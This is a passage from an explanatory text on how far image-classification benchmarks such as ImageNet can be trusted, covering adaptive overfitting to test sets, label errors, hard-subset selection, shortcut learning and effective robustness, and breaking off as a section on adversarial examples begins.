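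In practice, researchers don't meet the condition that the models are finished in advance. A team trains a model, checks its score on the test pictures, changes something and tries again. The team learns a little about the test pictures from each score, so it can gradually fit its models to them without ever training on them.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a test score without any skill at the task. For a task with two possible answers, the attacker submits $k$ lists of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. The attacker then submits, for each test item, the answer that most of the kept lists give. These lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The score rises above 50% by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels used for scoring,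 but the final list is still no better than random guessing on other items. By a rough calculation, 400 lists are enough to score about 57% on 4,000 labels, the number used in the paper's simulation.

A guarantee for this kind of work has to cover every model that any sequence of scores could have led to. A test with $n$ pictures has $n+1$ possible scores, so after $k$ rounds there are about $(n+1)^{k-1}$ models to cover. Replacing $k$ with that number in the formula gives a much weaker guarantee.

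| Models scored on 50,000 pictures | Margin if all are fixed in advance | Margin if each may depend on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 33 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 points | no guarantee |

The last column is a worst case, and the coin-flip attack shows that losses can grow with the square root of $k$. Researchers have tried more than a thousand models on ImageNet. If they had behaved like the attacker, the scores would have become useless long ago.

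### Why honest researchers overfit so little

Blum and Hardt designed their Ladder for competition organisers. The organiser announces a new submission's score only if it beats the participant's best so far by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can set at most about a hundred records, so most submissions give them almost no information about the test set. The coin-flip attack then mostly fails, because each new record is harder for another random list to beat. The possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$, roughly as $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for a test set of $n$ examples. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on photo quality, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

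Nobody ran ImageNet with the Ladder, and anyone can score a model on the validation pictures as often as they like. But Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may come close to following the Ladder without being told to. A researcher who keeps a new model only if it clearly beats the old one doesn't use the small score differences that the attack depends on.

This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation. For a million models and 50,000 pictures, the Ladder's formula gives about 8 points before constant factors, far more than the observed losses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Hundreds of laboratories that read one another's papers may be similar to one participant with hundreds of accounts.

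Another explanation is that the models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. For equally accurate models with independent mistakes, the figure would be 62%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the pictures and wrong on the same 4.7%.

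Testing many models is less likely to produce a lucky score when the models are similar. A million copies of one model give only one chance of a lucky score, and near-copies give only a few more. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models one could score on 50,000 pictures and still have every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of about 550. An exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy, the average of the 66, gives 257,397, and taking their similarity into account raises this about fourfold. If one also assumes that some pictures are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the limit rises to a hundred million. The independence assumption is not quite true, since the models also tend to fail together on the harder pictures, but Mania and colleagues expect this to raise the limit further.

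These figures are for models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues have a version for adaptive research, but it requires every model the research might have produced to be close to one of a fairly small collection, which nobody can check. They also looked at an automatic search that picks network designs by their scores. Twenty of its designs, chosen at random, agreed on an average of 97.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, though networks that accurate would agree on about 94% even if their mistakes were unrelated.

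When two models are similar, the difference between their scores is also more precise than either score. If they agree on 85% of 50,000 pictures, chance typically shifts the difference by at most 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.28 if they agree on 62%. The same easy pictures raise both scores, so that part of the luck cancels out.

### Kaggle's hidden labels

To measure adaptive overfitting cleanly, researchers need two scores for each model, one on the test examples used to choose it and one on examples from the same source that were not used to choose it. ImageNet's competition had a hidden test set, but most papers report accuracy only on the validation set. Kaggle records both scores for every competition submission. Participants submit answers for the whole test set, but the public leaderboard shows their scores on only one part of it. They can overfit to this public part, but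 they get no feedback on the other, private part until the end, when Kaggle uses those scores to pick the winners. If the split is random, a drop from public to private score that is too large for chance indicates overfitting.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The researchers looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. Across all submissions, public and private accuracy were nearly equal in almost every competition, and when one improved, so did the other.

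Overfitting should be worst among the top 10% of submissions, and the results there were slightly more mixed. In a competition to predict car insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, top entries scored about one point higher on the public part than on the private one. In a speech-recognition competition with 24,263 submissions, top entries scored higher on the private part, which nobody could see, by about the same amount.

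Five of the 34 competitions had average gaps of more than two points. One had not split its data randomly, another had brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had very small public or private test sets, the smallest with 90 examples. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples, a fifth of the size of ImageNet's validation set.

They did find traces of overfitting. In most of the four largest competitions, the gaps were bigger than chance would produce. This was clearest among the top submissions and least clear among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if teams were slowly adapting to the leaderboard. But the gaps were usually below one point, and with more than 100,000 test examples, even a tiny gap can be distinguished from chance.

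Unlike ImageNet, Kaggle competitions end after a while and limit how often people can submit. The study therefore covers heavy use for a limited time, and only the rebuilt test sets cover a decade of unlimited use. The two kinds of evidence agree, so it is fairly safe to say that choosing models by their ImageNet scores inflated those scores only slightly. Training on the test data itself, a common worry with language models, is a different problem.

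### Where the wrong labels came from

ImageNet's makers collected pictures with a search term, and workers then confirmed that each picture showed what the term described. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the label therefore usually reflects the search term, and often not the most prominent object in the picture. One validation picture is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake. The two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts, so a worker who saw the picture next to the definition of a horned viper probably had no reason to object. Volkov and colleagues confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Other labels are arbitrary because classes overlap. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for laptops and notebook computers.

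In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set by asking people to accept or reject names that several models had proposed. Recent models' gains were much smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. By then, some models' answers also matched the new labels better than the original labels did.

Volkov and colleagues relabeled the 50,000 pictures from scratch. Seven trained annotators went through them in groups of related classes and drew a box around each object, with suggestions from several models. At first they tried to mark everything, but balloon pictures, for instance, contained cars a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. They switched to marking what a person notices on first viewing. The resulting labels, called ReImageNet, contain more than one class for a third of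 the pictures. The original label is wrong for about 6,000 pictures, or 12%. About 4,150 of these show an object from a different class, and in the other 1,886 the annotators found no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group in Prague, revised these numbers too, by re-examining 2,597 pictures to which ReImageNet had assigned no class. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of them as outside the 1,000 classes and the other 2,123 as uncertain. After searching the web for the originals and comparing each picture with similar classes, the team confirmed that 655 lay outside. Another 962 showed an ImageNet object, and the team could not decide about the remaining 980. Even if all 980 lay outside, pictures outside the classes would make up 3.3% of the validation set, compared with the 3.8% that Volkov and colleagues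 reported.

The two complete relabellings also differ from each other. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calculates that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to the labels of Beyer and colleagues, and that the two agree on whether the original label is wrong for 86% of the pictures. Both error rates are far above the 0.3% that ImageNet's makers found in their own, more lenient check.

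### When wrong labels change the order

Random labelling mistakes lower the scores of good models without changing their order. Take a task with two classes, and suppose that a share $w$ of the labels is wrong, regardless of the model or the picture. A model with true accuracy $a$ gets credit when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

$$(1-w)\,a + w\,(1-a) = w + (1-2w)\,a$$

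As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, this rises with $a$, so the better model still scores higher. With 12% wrong labels, a one-point lead shrinks to 0.76 points, and the tester needs more examples to detect it. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) concluded that to find the better of two classifiers on a two-class task like this one, someone who can afford a fixed number of noisy labels should get one label each for many examples instead of several labels each for fewer.

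With a thousand classes, a model that errs will rarely match a wrong label by chance, but it may have learned to. Let $w$ be the share of pictures that are wrongly labelled, $a$ a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures, and $m$ the share of wrongly labelled pictures on which it gives the same wrong label. Its measured accuracy is then $(1-w)a + wm$. Wrong labels don't change the models' ranking by $a$ if $m$ is the same for all of them, but if $m$ differs, a model can gain by reproducing wrong labels. With $w$ at 12%, a one-point lead on the correctly labelled pictures disappears once the other model reproduces the wrong labels 7.3 points more often.

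Models trained on ImageNet do reproduce its wrong labels. The training pictures came from the same procedure as the test pictures, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a check in which about a tenth of the training labels disagreed with a model's predictions. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report imply that EVA-02, the best network they tested, gave the original label for at least a third of the 4,150 pictures judged to show something else. The new label may be wrong in some of these cases, but it is very unlikely to be wrong in all of them.

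Volkov and colleagues compared ten models on the original and corrected labels, leaving out the pictures with no valid class.

| Model | Learned from | Original labels | Corrected labels | Rank, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 → 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2 → 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 → 5 |
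| SigLIP2-g | Pictures with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4 → 3 |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet labels, in its last stage | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5 → 7 |
| SigLIP2 | Pictures with text | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 → 4 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | General text and pictures | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8 → 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | General text and pictures | 71.0% | 77.0% | 9 → 9 |
| Gemma 4 | General text and pictures | 69.5% | 74.9% | 10 → 10 |

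Models trained in the same way keep the same order. The order changes only where a model trained on pictures with text overtakes one trained on ImageNet labels. For example, SigLIP2-g was 0.3 points behind EfficientNetV2 and is now 0.8 points ahead.

Part of the general rise comes from more generous scoring, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of a picture's valid labels. But SigLIP2-g still leads EfficientNetV2 by 0.9 points on pictures with a single label. Some of the other swaps involve differences of about 0.2 points, close to what chance could produce.

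During the 2010s, nearly all the competing networks were trained on ImageNet's labels, so they had similar opportunities to learn the mistakes in them. This probably helped keep those mistakes from distorting the rankings. That protection is weaker now that people use the same test to compare such networks with general-purpose models.

### Hard pictures and bad labels

When the best models score near the top of a benchmark, researchers often make a harder one by keeping only the examples that models get wrong. ImageNet-Hard, for example, has 10,980 pictures, about half of them from ImageNet, that a model called CLIP misclassified in each of 324 zoomed crops. The aim was to collect unusual views and half-hidden objects, but this method can also collect mislabeled pictures, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

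Guo measured the effect by applying several such selection rules to the ImageNet validation set, where ReImageNet shows which labels are wrong.

| Pictures kept | Share of all pictures | Share of those with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard network fails | about 25% | 28% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| CLIP fails on all 324 crops | 3.3% | 53.6% |
| All 66 networks in a test group fail | 3.8% | 61% |

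The reason is simple arithmetic. If a share $\pi$ of all labels is wrong, and a rule keeps a share $f$ of all pictures and a share $c$ of the wrongly labelled ones, then the share of wrong labels among the pictures it keeps is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Stricter rules make both $c$ and $f$ smaller, but $f$ falls faster because good networks eventually recognise most correctly labelled pictures. When all 66 networks had to fail on a picture for it to be kept, about 21% of the wrongly labelled pictures remained, compared with fewer than 2% of the others. The makers of a hard test want correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name, and only 11% of the remaining pictures fit that description.

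Guo traced 5,646 pictures in ImageNet-Hard back to the validation set. Of the 5,464 for which ReImageNet gives a clear verdict, 32% had no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. ImageNet-Hard had already removed 2,280 pictures with doubtful labels and estimated that 14.7% of the rest were still mislabeled.

Guo then rescored the models, accepting only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in each picture. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The rise was small because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The best model gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong, but lost credit for 13% of those originally marked right, because it had named an object that was not in the picture.

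Selecting pictures that a network gets wrong does not have to end this way. ImageNet-A was selected in the same way, but people then picked out the clear pictures with a single object. One person relabelled a sample of 200 for Guo and found about 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet as a whole, but could not decide on 60 of the pictures. Other researchers still need to confirm the figures in Guo's paper, a single-author preprint whose data are not yet public. AI coding agents designed and ran its experiments under Guo's direction.

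Guo also checked the labels after selecting the pictures. Of the 5,735 validation pictures that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong, 444 showed only the labelled object according to both relabellings. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on the full selection and 44% on the checked pictures. The models still got more than half of the checked pictures wrong, and wrong labels did not cause those errors.

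## How image classifiers come to rely on cues that fail elsewhere

A classifier can label images correctly by relying on a cue that holds only in pictures like those it was trained on. If most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, green ground predicts "cow" almost as well as the animal does. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. A test set from the same source has the same pattern, so a classifier that relies on the ground can score as well as one that relies on the animal. The difference appears only on other data, such as photographs of camels on grass.

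Two papers from 2025 argue that a stable ranking of models can hide their use of shortcuts and does not show that shortcuts are rare. Miller and colleagues found that models mostly keep their ranking on new data. This seems to conflict with the use of shortcuts, because if models earned their high scores partly through shortcuts, the top models should lose the most when the shortcuts fail.

### Why training favours a shortcut

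Training adjusts a network to make fewer errors on the training examples, so the network can come to rely on any cue that reduces those errors. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a sign of the disease.

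Some made-up numbers show how this happens. Suppose that half the X-rays in a hospital's archive show a collapsed lung. The signs in the lung itself point to the right answer 80% of the time. A tube appears in 90% of the pictures with a collapsed lung and in 10% of the others, since patients get tubes for other reasons too. Network A uses only the lung. Network B uses both cues and combines them in the best possible way, which, if the cues err independently, means adding up their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

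$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The lung's weight is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and the tube's is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. Network B adds the weight of each cue that points to a collapsed lung, subtracts the weight of each cue that doesn't, and outputs "collapsed" when the total is above zero. Because the tube has the larger weight, the output matches the tube cue whenever the two cues disagree.

An emergency department then uses both networks on patients who don't have a tube yet. For a patient with clear signs of a collapsed lung, network B's sum is $1.39 - 2.20 = -0.81$, so it outputs "healthy".

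| | Network A (lung only) | Network B (lung and tube) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pictures from the archive | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on untreated patients, half of them with a collapsed lung | 80% | 50% |
| Share of collapsed lungs found among untreated patients | 80% | 0% |

A hospital that relied on the benchmark would choose network B. A larger test set from the same archive would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong choice. Network B learned the signs in the lung, but the absence of the tube always outweighs them.

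A classifier can also rely on cues that reveal which hospital an image came from. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, cite Zech and colleagues' 2018 study of a pneumonia detector as evidence that a model trained at one hospital may do poorly at another with different patients or equipment. If pneumonia is much more common at one of two hospitals and that hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable trace, a network trained on images from both can raise its score by telling the scanners apart. People may be unable to see such a trace, just as nobody has yet found the features that let networks predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

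However, a change in score between hospitals doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. The slides for *On the limits of cross-domain* (2020) give results for a chest X-ray system called Chester on pictures from Maryland and Spain. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random picture with the condition gets a higher score than a random one without it. For "infiltration", the AUC was 0.73 in Maryland and 0.60 in Spain, but for pneumonia it was 0.73 in Maryland and 0.83 in Spain. The slides also report poor agreement between groups that had each relabelled the same Maryland pictures, so some of the difference between hospitals may come from how pneumonia was labelled in each dataset.

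### Texture and shape

In ordinary photographs, the surface of an object can be enough to identify it. A network that recognises elephant skin can name the animal without using its outline. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify an image by its surface or its outline when the two conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

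| | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. There were many such answers because some images were hard for both people and networks.

A network can do well on ImageNet with very little information about shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that processes each picture only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it can't use the arrangement of distant parts. Its top-5 accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. They then made a new training set by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network reached only 10.0% on this set.

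A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed the shape in 81% of its answers to the conflict images, up from 22%. It also coped better with almost every distortion the team tried, except blur. Its top-1 accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on normal pictures raised accuracy to 76.7%. The same network design can therefore learn to use either cue, depending on its training data.

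In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding. They object that style transfer copied colours and bits of outline along with the texture, and that it covered the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the image than shape did. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

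Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine detail to remove texture. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to remove overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to remove local shape as well. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without overall shape. Without local shape, it kept only 28%, while the twenty human participants kept 76%.

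The two results conflict less than their titles do. Geirhos and colleagues count many small bottles side by side as a bottle texture, so their "texture" can include small shapes. Both results are consistent with a network that recognises objects from small pieces and makes little use of how the pieces are arranged. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and the network may behave differently on harder ones.

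Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images rely more on texture and models for medical images more on colour. In those fields, the cue may be part of what the label means. It becomes a shortcut only if it stops predicting the label in the data the model is used on.

### Random backgrounds in ObjectNet

One way to look for shortcuts is to photograph objects where people don't usually see them. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected a test set with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. They compare these controls to those in a scientific experiment, which keep a subject from solving the task through a trivial correlation. Performance on ObjectNet was 40 to 45% lower than on other benchmarks.

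*ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) objected that the ObjectNet team had given whole cluttered scenes to models meant to recognise single objects. ImageNet also has pictures with several objects, but Borji suspected that ObjectNet has more. A follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), drew boxes around the objects in the 18,574 pictures from the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and gave the models only what was inside the boxes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that Borji's correction makes the drop in accuracy smaller, but that the drop is still substantial.

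Even the corrected drop in accuracy doesn't measure shortcuts alone. ObjectNet changes the background, rotation and viewpoint together, and a network trained without images of chairs from below may fail to recognise one from that angle even if it doesn't rely on backgrounds. The models' ranking on ImageNet also carried over quite well to ObjectNet. In Taori and colleagues' comparison of models with standard ImageNet training, a straight-line fit to ImageNet accuracy, on a stretched scale, accounted for 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy.

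### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Collecting thousands of new photographs is expensive, so much of the research on robustness has altered existing ones by computer. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, adds noise, blur, fog, snow or compression damage to ImageNet pictures at several levels of severity. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether models that withstand such changes also do better on unaltered photographs from a new source.

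To answer this, they had to separate robustness from accuracy in general. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on new data, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on the new data, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only five. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model's accuracy on new data with what one would expect from its standard accuracy. They call the difference effective robustness:

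$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test, and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new data. The function $\beta$ is the line they fitted to 78 models that had only standard ImageNet training. Recht and colleagues' line for their new ImageNet pictures can serve as a rough $\beta$. For a model with 76% standard accuracy, it predicts 1.11 × 76 − 20.2 = 64.2%. If the model gets 66%, its effective robustness is 1.8 points.

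A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and the new data, so high effective robustness does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare a model's accuracy on new data with that of the same model without the special training. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist deliberate pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but were 8.5 points less accurate than the same models without that training.

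Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to computer-made corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on Recht and colleagues' new pictures, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average of all of them, but models trained on brightness changes still gained little on natural photographs. ImageNet-C may still be useful to someone who expects fog or a noisy camera, but it is a poor guide to how well a model will classify pictures from a new source.

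The term "effective robustness" has since acquired a second meaning. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses it for accuracy on new data divided by standard accuracy. The two models above would score 94% and 84% on this measure. The two definitions can produce different rankings of models whose standard accuracies differ.

### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to keep a model from relying on unstable cues. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including plain training, on seven datasets that each contain data from several sources. With all nine carefully implemented and tuned, plain training did as well as the best of the other eight.

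Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the datasets contain no shortcut that stops working, so ignoring shortcuts can't improve a model's score on them. This would explain the results without assuming that the special methods don't work or that shortcuts rarely matter.

In the chest-tube example, let $q$ be the share of X-rays at a second hospital for which the tube gives the right answer. Network B always follows the tube, so its accuracy there is $q$, while network A stays at 80%. If $q$ falls from 90% to 85%, network B loses five points but still comes first. The ranking reverses only if $q$ drops below 80%. At 85%, a benchmark built from the second hospital's X-rays would show that models that did well at the first hospital still do well, even though the better one relies on a shortcut.

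An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives a general form of this condition. A shift exposes a model's reliance on an irrelevant cue only if the link between the cue and the label reverses in the new data or weakens enough. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive this result and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the condition holds. They found that most of the leading datasets still show accuracy on the line, which makes them misspecified as tests of shortcuts. They suggest instead using data from before and after an outside event, such as a pandemic, that changes which cues go together.

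Their proof shows that a shift with a clear line does not expose harmful shortcuts, but not that every shift without one does. Stanford HAI reports that the team recommends choosing benchmarks because they lack the line. This could also bring in tests that are simply noisy, since Miller and colleagues broke the line just by adding random pixel noise.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. If the tube points to the correct label in 85% of the X-rays a hospital will see, network B will make fewer mistakes there, and the benchmark correctly ranked it first. However, its mistakes will fall mainly on patients for whom the tube points to the wrong label, and overall accuracy does not show this.

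### Searching for pictures on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such groups inside existing benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. It records each model's accuracy on familiar data and which new pictures the model gets right. It then searches for a set of new pictures on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse.

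Trying every possible set would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each picture $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\right) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the weighted new pictures. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$, the number of pictures wanted, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly it does so. The table shows the largest sets for which the team reports a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

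| Task and new data | All new pictures | Largest set found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system, finding or no finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tumour tissue from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects in another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue from a second new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
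| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The team trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between a model's accuracy on familiar X-rays and its accuracy on new ones was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected ones. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged middle part of the chest. On the wildlife pictures, the search tended to leave out daylight pictures with a bobcat in the centre and to keep infrared shots and pictures in which the bobcat was half hidden.

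Anyone who searches enough pictures for failures will find some, so the team also measured the correlations on models that had played no part in the search. The correlations stayed negative. In the chest X-rays, the pattern weakened but remained when the search and the check used models from different families of network designs. Random sets of the same size kept the usual positive correlation. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and many models do share these failures. This is better evidence of shared failures than results on a set built from one network's mistakes, such as ImageNet-A, which was built using a ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that for models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

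The sizes of the sets are easier to misread. A correlation depends on how the models differ, so a picture that every model gets right has almost no effect on it. If 9,000 such pictures are added to 1,000 on which better models do worse, accuracy varies only a tenth as much between models, but in plain percentages its correlation with familiar accuracy stays exactly the same. The search has to find a set of a given size and can use such pictures to reach it. They were plentiful among the ImageNet pictures that Mania and colleagues studied. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients for whom a better model does worse.

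Better models do better on all the X-rays together, which also limits how much they can lose on the selected ones. The selected X-rays outnumber the remaining 16,433 by 3.3 to 1, so for every point better models lose on the selected ones, they must on average gain more than about 3.3 points on the rest.

It is also uncertain whether shortcuts are the cause. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern in a task with two answers, because better models score lower on mislabelled X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against simple difficulty or label noise because the correlation is near zero on the pictures models most often get wrong. But nearly all models fail on those pictures, so there is little difference between models to correlate. Wrong labels are a serious concern for chest X-rays because *On the limits of cross-domain* lists the test collection among those labelled by software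 with fixed rules.

The clinical data help only a little. The label "Pleural Other" applied to 61% of all the new X-rays and 68% of the selected ones, a real difference but too small to separate the two groups clearly. The groups also differed in their proportions of men and women, racial groups and patients with medical devices. For the ordinary photographs, the team used language models to describe what the selected pictures had in common. The answers included "frost" and "motion blur", but the team did not find this method reliable. Having doctors relabel a sample of the selected X-rays would show how much of the pattern comes from wrong labels.

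The finding that better models do better on average still holds, and a buyer with a similar mix of pictures can rely on it. But a straight line is poor evidence that shortcuts are rare, and a hospital that mainly treats diseases of the pleura would need scores for those patients.

### More varied training data

Among the remedies that Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts. The gains were small on dataset shifts such as Recht and colleagues' new pictures. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness on those pictures, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection, had −0.23, so training on many pictures does not guarantee a gain. One of the strongest models lost 7.5 points of accuracy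 instead of the expected 8.6.

The chest-tube example suggests why variety in training data matters more than quantity. More X-rays from the archive would leave the tube as good a predictor as before. If instead half the training pictures come from the archive and half from untreated patients, a tube appears in 45% of the pictures with a collapsed lung and in 5% of the others. Its absence is then weaker evidence of health, with a weight of $\ln(0.55/0.95) = -0.55$, and clear signs in the lung outweigh it. The retrained network finds 80% of the collapsed lungs among untreated patients, where network B found none. But its accuracy on the archive falls from 90% to 85%, because it relies less on the tube, which is a good predictor there.

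Real models show a similar trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on sets with a growing share of examples in which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. As the share grew, both models became more accurate on test examples with kinds of shortcut absent from the training examples, but less accurate on ordinary questions, so a developer who looked only at ordinary questions would have had reason to reject the change.

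CLIP and its successors were trained on much more varied data: hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, which show the same object as a photograph, a drawing and a toy, and in many different places. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, models trained on pictures with text came closest to people in which cues they relied on. Better training also helped without captions. When the pictures had lost their local shape, the older ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%, compared with 76% for people. The two improved models therefore closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between the older ResNet-50 and people, though on just one kind of damage, and some other designs, such as EfficientNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

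It is harder to tell how much of the drop on new photographs remains for the newest models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested models trained on pictures paired with text, without first training them further on the benchmark data. Models that did better on the familiar data also tended to do better on the pictures OODSelect had chosen, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. The "familiar" pictures may have been just as new to these models as the selected ones, or the models may have trained on both, since many of the datasets are public. To test a model trained on much of the web for shortcuts, researchers need pictures that were not online when its training data were collected.

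## Adversarial examples and how much they matter in practice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier fail. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice no difference, yet a network that classified the original correctly then gets it wrong, often with high confidence. The tests described so far did not include such attacks. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this problem, an ordinary network classifies 94.8% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but 0.0% under attack. How much this matters in practice depends on who has a reason to attack and what they are free to change.

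### How tiny changes add up

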